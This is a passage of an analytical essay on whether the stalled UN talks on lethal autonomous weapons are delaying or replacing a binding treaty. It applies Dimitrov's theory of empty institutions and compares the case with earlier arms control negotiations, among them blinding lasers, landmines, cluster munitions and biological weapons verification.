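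A stalled process that at first only delays a binding rule can also end up taking its place. Pope Leo XIV and many humanitarian groups want rules before AI weapons become too common to regulate easily, according to ABC News. If they are right about the risk, each postponement makes a treaty less likely, and eventually it will be too late for one, even if no conference ever decides against it.

### Institutions designed not to deliver

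Radoslav Dimitrov, a political scientist at Western University in Canada, makes the strongest argument that a stalled process can take the place of a binding rule. In environmental politics, he noticed that governments sometimes respond to failed talks by creating a permanent body that cannot do what the talks were meant to do.

Dimitrov's first example was forests. Governments failed to agree on a forest treaty before the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio, kept talking for most of the decade, and in 2000 set up the United Nations Forum on Forests. Dimitrov (2005), in *Hostage to Norms*, calls it "a hollow entity deliberately deprived of decision-making powers", yet every state takes part in it. He gives two reasons. One is a shared belief that countries should handle environmental problems together, so a government that abandons failed talks seems to be behaving badly. The other is that some governments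 want a "decoy" to head off real rules.

Governments that are embarrassed to leave may create a hollow body even though they sincerely want a treaty, but a decoy requires someone who intends it to fail and someone else who is deceived by it.

Dimitrov turned this into a general theory in a 2020 article, *Empty Institutions in Global Environmental Politics*. He argues that empty institutions hide failed negotiations by giving the public an impression of progress, and make inaction look legitimate by absorbing pressure for something better. In an interview on the Ecopolitics Podcast, he describes governments pointing to the empty institution and saying, "We don't need anything else."

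The article covers three cases: the forest forum, the UN Commission on Sustainable Development and the 2009 Copenhagen Accord on climate change. Dimitrov attended 21 rounds of negotiations for this research. This gave him unusually good evidence about how the bodies were designed, because delegates will say in a corridor that they removed a power on purpose but won't write it in a report. His evidence about whether an empty body reduces public pressure is weaker, because someone in the negotiating room can't see what voters and campaigners would have demanded without it.

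The forest forum fits the theory best. Its members adopted a non-binding instrument in 2007, and in 2015 they extended the arrangement to 2030 without opening talks on a treaty. But several large forest countries had opposed a treaty since before the Rio summit, so there might not have been one even without the forum.

The other two cases did not last. The Commission on Sustainable Development met for twenty years to follow up the promises made at Rio, but its sessions in 2007 and 2011 visibly failed to produce an agreed outcome, and governments replaced it in 2013. The Copenhagen Accord was a list of voluntary pledges that the climate conference only "took note" of, and in 2010 it would have been reasonable to call it empty. Five years later governments adopted the Paris Agreement, a treaty that also rests on national pledges. The targets are still not binding, but the Accord now seems to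 have been at least partly preparation for the treaty. Calling the Geneva talks empty in 2026 could prove wrong in the same way.

### Is the Geneva process an empty one?

Applied to autonomous weapons, the substitution argument has three premises:

1. States designed the process so that it would not produce a binding rule.
2. The process occupies the place where they would otherwise negotiate one.
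3. It lowers the pressure for one.

If all three are true, the talks are taking the place of a treaty. If only the first two are true, the talks may be delaying a treaty, but its supporters still want it and can still pursue it elsewhere.

The claim about design is wrong for the CCW as a whole. Unlike the forest forum, the CCW exists to produce binding protocols, and it has produced five. Its first mandate on autonomous weapons, in 2013, was modest because hardly any government was ready to negotiate, and campaigners welcomed it.

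The claim fits the latest mandate better. Before the conference, Løvold reported, Stop Killer Robots urged states to reject any mandate that left the outcome open, calling it "a meaningless waste of resources". States accepted one after Russia and the United States removed the words that would have committed the group to a binding text, and Løvold calls the result a "non-committal process". But Brazil, Austria and the other supporters helped write that mandate, and they accepted it because they hoped it would lead to a treaty. Dimitrov's description of embarrassed governments fits them better than his description of a decoy. Even the objectors agreed that the group must produce an instrument, a requirement the forest forum does not have.

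The second premise holds for now, because many states still want to negotiate in the CCW. In October the General Assembly's committee voted to call on the CCW to negotiate, although it could have proposed talks of its own. In September Brazil spoke for 47 countries that wanted to negotiate "within the CCW", according to Automated Decision Research.

Still, the supporters are choosing to keep negotiations in the CCW. Nothing in the Convention stops them from negotiating outside it, as states did on cluster munitions. Some governments have also hinted that their patience is limited. Belgium warned in October that failure to adopt a treaty mandate "would significantly weaken stakeholders' confidence" in the Convention. Pakistan, which has supported a ban on autonomous weapons since 2013 but blocks the talks on fissile material, told the conference that its decision "makes or breaks the credibility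 of this convention". If these governments meant what they said, more states would accept an invitation to negotiate outside the Convention in 2027 than would have in 2021.

### Has pressure fallen?

The third premise matters most, because a process that leaves pressure intact isn't doing what Dimitrov's empty institutions do.

Publicly declared support has not fallen. According to Automated Decision Research, the number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the chair's draft rose from 46 at the end of 2025 to 76 by September 2026. The ICRC (2026) renewed its call for binding rules as the November conference closed. Some of the other evidence is weaker. Løvold cites a poll for the Future of Life Institute in which 94% of British respondents favoured a treaty on AI weapons, but the institute campaigns for that treaty, and few respondents are likely to say they oppose controlling a weapon.

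The talks have not hidden their failure very well either, although some officials tried to present the results favourably. In September the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, announced that 128 countries had agreed to a deal, which The Express Tribune reported under the headline *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The Washington Post's account of what the Americans and Russians had removed came three weeks later. In November the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, spoke of a "significant achievement", though she conceded that one could also call the glass half empty. By then favourable descriptions were having less effect, and the Associated Press report that ABC News carried began by saying that efforts to set firm rules "ran aground". Talks that the press describes as a failure on the first day won't relieve much of the pressure for a binding rule.

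The substitution argument has better evidence on pressure, meaning what a government loses by going without a treaty, than on support. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, wanted a binding deal by the end of 2026. That deadline will pass without one, he leaves office the same month, and the objectors have lost almost nothing because there is already a new date in 2028. The failures of 2021 and 2026 each came with a new mandate, so governments never had to admit that the talks were over.

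Pressure for a binding rule grew after the weak mandate of December 2021, although it should have dropped if new mandates absorb pressure. Human Rights Watch told states to leave the talks, 70 governments issued a joint statement on autonomous weapons at the General Assembly in October 2022, and the Latin American and Caribbean meeting at Belén called for a binding instrument in February 2023. The 2023 mandate was more ambitious, but the General Assembly still passed another resolution the following year. That mandate may have reduced pressure from some campaigners, since by 2026 Human Rights Watch was again placing its hopes in a CCW conference.

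The stalled talks seem to divert pressure for a treaty more than they reduce it. Campaigners and willing governments put their effort into the wording of the next mandate, where one objector can undo their work, and so have less left for a process that an objector could not stop. A government willing to host talks elsewhere could fix this quickly, which would not be true if demand for a treaty had disappeared.

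### If the talks had ended in 2021

Suppose the 2021 review conference had agreed on nothing and Austria had then invited willing states to Vienna. If those states had moved as fast as the landmine and cluster munition processes, they could have finished a treaty on autonomous weapons during 2023. By that estimate, the talks have already delayed a binding rule by at least three years.

But a treaty negotiated in 2022 would have differed from one negotiated now. The 70 governments behind the 2022 statement were asking for internationally agreed rules, and some of them might not have signed a treaty. Today 130 governments say they support one. Negotiators would also have started without the chair's draft, at a time when Russia's invasion of Ukraine was making drones look indispensable to most of Europe. An early treaty might well have been a small one that Germany and Poland stayed out of.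 Whether that would have been better than a possible larger treaty in 2029 depends on how many armies will have adopted the weapons by then and whether they would give them up.

The talks probably made no difference to Russia and the United States. Both would have objected to new prohibitions in Vienna or New York as much as in Geneva, and they would have stayed away. Any effect of the talks must therefore be on other states.

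### What the talks may have prepared

The argument for preparation can be put in the same form:

1. The talks have produced things that a treaty needs.
2. Those things would not otherwise exist, or would have taken much longer.
3. They will still be usable when states are ready for a treaty.

It is easy to accept that a stalled process can delay a binding rule without replacing it. In 2013 delegates could not say which weapons they were discussing, but in 2026 they agreed on a characterisation. In 2023 the expert group accepted that states must not use these weapons if they cannot comply with the law of war. This adds nothing to the law, but it gave the group a starting point for sorting weapons into those to prohibit and those to regulate. The chair's drafts from May 2025, December 2025 and August 2026 are also public and predate the last-night deletions, so any group of states could propose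 one of them as a basis for talks elsewhere.

The text is mostly a product of the talks. Much of the vocabulary came from national policies, and the idea of combining bans with regulation came partly from campaigners and the ICRC, but it took thirty days of formal meetings to fit these together in words that dozens of governments would accept. No outside event could have done this, although the war in Ukraine probably made delegates more willing to sit through the meetings.

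The growing support is harder to explain, but regional diplomacy accounts for it better than the war in Ukraine does. Automated Decision Research lists 30 states that came to back the draft in 2026. Of these, 26 did so at the March session, when the group of African parties made a joint statement, and four more followed in September. If governments had come to want a treaty simply because the war showed what drones can do, support should have risen fastest in 2022 and 2023 and in countries near the fighting. Instead, it rose four years into the war and in other regions, while governments near Russia have tended to be more cautious about a treaty.

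Africa has had its own drone wars, though, in Ethiopia and Sudan among other places, and these may have mattered to governments there. The count is also biased towards the talks as an explanation, since no state could endorse the draft before it existed. The broader figure of 130 states is a fairer test, but it has been rising through years of both war and talks, and there are too few dates to separate their effects.

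The most doubtful part is whether the results will last. An agreed text gives later talks a minimum to build on, but it can also limit what they achieve. The supporters all joined the consensus on the September report, which leaves out predictability and reliability. When seven of them proposed negotiations in October, they built on that report's "conclusions and recommendations", as Løvold noted. If they now try to return to the August draft, a reluctant government can reply that they have already accepted less.

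### Two conferences under the same rule

Earlier CCW talks give some idea of when consensus leads to a rule. Twice, a single review conference dealt with two weapons, so the forum, year and decision rule were the same for both.

The first was the conference that opened in Vienna in September 1995. Sweden and Switzerland had raised the question of blinding lasers at an international Red Cross conference in 1986, and the ICRC held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991. By 1995 the weapons were close to deployment. The US Army was developing a portable laser, and a Chinese company was advertising one at arms fairs. Human Rights Watch published details of the American programmes that May, and on 1 September Defense Secretary William Perry announced that the United States would not use lasers designed to blind people permanently.

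The conference adopted a protocol six weeks later. It bans the use and transfer of lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, but not their manufacture. It also exempts blinding as a side effect of other military lasers, such as those that measure range or guide bombs. Armies could keep the lasers they valued, because the ban covered only a type they did not yet depend on. The same delegations failed to finish their work on landmines, which most of their countries had in stock, and adjourned until the next year.

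The talks on lasers benefited from preparation, because the ICRC's experts had collected the medical evidence and worked out the distinctions years before the diplomats needed them. American policy also helped, because once the Pentagon had given up the weapon, it stood to gain if others did the same. A hopeful parallel for autonomous weapons would be a narrow ban on a kind of weapon that no major army yet relies on, with explicit exemptions for the rest. Most treaty supporters want something different, and after the attack in Zaporizhzhia it may be late for such a ban.

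The other occasion was the review conference of November 2006. It refused to open treaty talks on cluster munitions, after which Norway pursued a treaty outside that forum. It also ended five years of work on anti-vehicle mines, which armies lay against tanks but which also destroy buses and aid convoys. Denmark and the United States had proposed a protocol in 2001 that would have required the mines to be detectable, and some of them to destroy or deactivate themselves. About thirty states eventually backed the idea. Russia, China and several others did not, saying that existing rules were enough or that the changes would cost too much.

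On the conference's last day, about 25 countries, including the United States, declared that they would apply similar limits as national policy. They promised, for example, not to use undetectable anti-vehicle mines outside marked areas. No country started a process outside the CCW, and states have raised the subject there several times since without a result.

There was little pressure for a binding rule that the declarations could have relieved. Anti-vehicle mines injured far fewer people than anti-personnel mines, and no large campaign had formed around them. The leading advocate of a protocol was the United States, which had stayed out of the landmine treaty and would hardly have led a similar process against Russia and China. A treaty outside the CCW needs a host with nothing to lose from it, and the host would have been the United States, a military power that wanted its rivals bound.

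### The biological weapons protocol

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans the weapons but has no inspectors. From January 1995 a group open to all its members negotiated a protocol to add declarations and laboratory visits. The group's Hungarian chair, Tibor Tóth, worked from a "rolling text" much as in den Bosch did, and in spring 2001 he produced a complete compromise draft of about 200 pages. On 25 July the United States rejected it. The American ambassador, Donald Mahley, said that the protocol would not catch cheats and would expose biodefence work and commercial secrets, and that no redrafting would change his government's mind.

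On the last afternoon of the review conference that December, the American delegation proposed ending the group's mandate. The conference adjourned for a year without a decision. In November 2002 the members agreed to meet annually to "discuss, and promote common understanding and effective action" on a short list of topics that did not include verification.

Of all the weapons cases, the Biological Weapons Convention talks come closest to an empty institution. One state did not want a binding protocol, and the others preferred meetings to nothing. The meetings continued for almost two decades with no power to reopen the question. Members added a support unit in 2006, initially with three staff, but otherwise relied on voluntary annual reports that many of them never submitted. The only new binding duty in those years came from the UN Security Council, which in 2004 required all states to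 keep biological, chemical and nuclear weapons out of the hands of terrorists and other non-state groups.

In December 2022, about twenty years after the verification talks collapsed, members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group to strengthen the treaty, with compliance and verification among its topics. The group aimed to finish by the end of 2025 but did not. The United States had ended the original talks, but in September 2025 President Trump told the General Assembly that it would lead an effort to check compliance using AI. As of 2026 the Convention still has no inspectors, and its next review conference is due by the end of 2027.

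Tóth's draft gives reason to doubt the preparation argument. Some governments, including Russia and Iran, wanted to return to the protocol, but Western governments replied that biology had changed too much since 2001 for the old methods to work. A text on autonomous weapons may go out of date faster because it has to describe software.

Even without the annual meetings, there would probably have been no protocol. In theory the other members could have adopted Tóth's text without the United States, but none of them seriously tried, and a laboratory inspection scheme that left out the world's largest biotechnology industry would have been of little use. The meetings did make it easier for everyone to stop pursuing a protocol.

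### Six cases side by side

The last cases in the comparison are the landmine, cluster munition and fissile material talks. The stall lengths are rough because deciding when a stall began takes some judgement.

| Subject | Length of stall | Exit to another forum | Interim measures | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | None | Not needed | American policy against them, 1995 | Binding CCW protocol, 1995 |
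| Landmines | About 1 year | Ottawa process, 1996 | National bans and halts to exports | Treaty, 1997, without the main producers |
| Cluster munitions | About 3 years | Oslo process, 2007 | A few national bans | Treaty, 2008, without the main producers |
| Anti-vehicle mines | 5 years, then dropped | None | Declarations by about 25 states | No new rule |
| Biological weapons verification | 25 years | None | Annual meetings, voluntary reports | No protocol |
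| Fissile material | 31 years | None | Four nuclear powers announced that they had stopped production | No treaty |

Autonomous weapons fall in the middle of the table. Five years after a conference first refused to negotiate on them, states have not left the talks to negotiate elsewhere, and many interim measures are in place.

The three shortest stalls ended in a treaty and the three longest did not. If the length of a stall were unrelated to its outcome, there would be a one in twenty chance of the three treaties following the three shortest stalls. Campaigners could take this as proof that states should leave stalled talks early.

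The evidence in the table is much weaker than it looks. Adopting a treaty ends a stall, so treaties go with short stalls almost by definition. States also leave stalled talks early when many of them want a rule and can do without the weapon, and both conditions would help a treaty in any forum. Leaving may therefore be more a sign that a treaty is within reach than a cause of one. Interim measures are even weaker evidence, because every subject in the table has some, whatever the result.

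The cases are also not a fair sample. People write about landmines because the treaty was a surprise, and about fissile material because the talks have failed for so long. Nobody keeps a list of the proposals that were dropped after one expert meeting. All six cases concern weapons, and four come from a single convention.

The chemical weapons talks don't fit this pattern. The Geneva disarmament body set up a working group on chemical weapons in 1980, and from 1984 its delegates kept a running draft of the treaty. Seven years of talks had not changed the Soviet Union's opposition to intrusive inspections, but when it accepted them in 1987, the delegates already had a draft that the major powers had helped write. The Cold War then ended, and in 1992, only five years after the Soviet change, they finished the Chemical Weapons Convention, with inspectors, deadlines and a list of banned chemicals.
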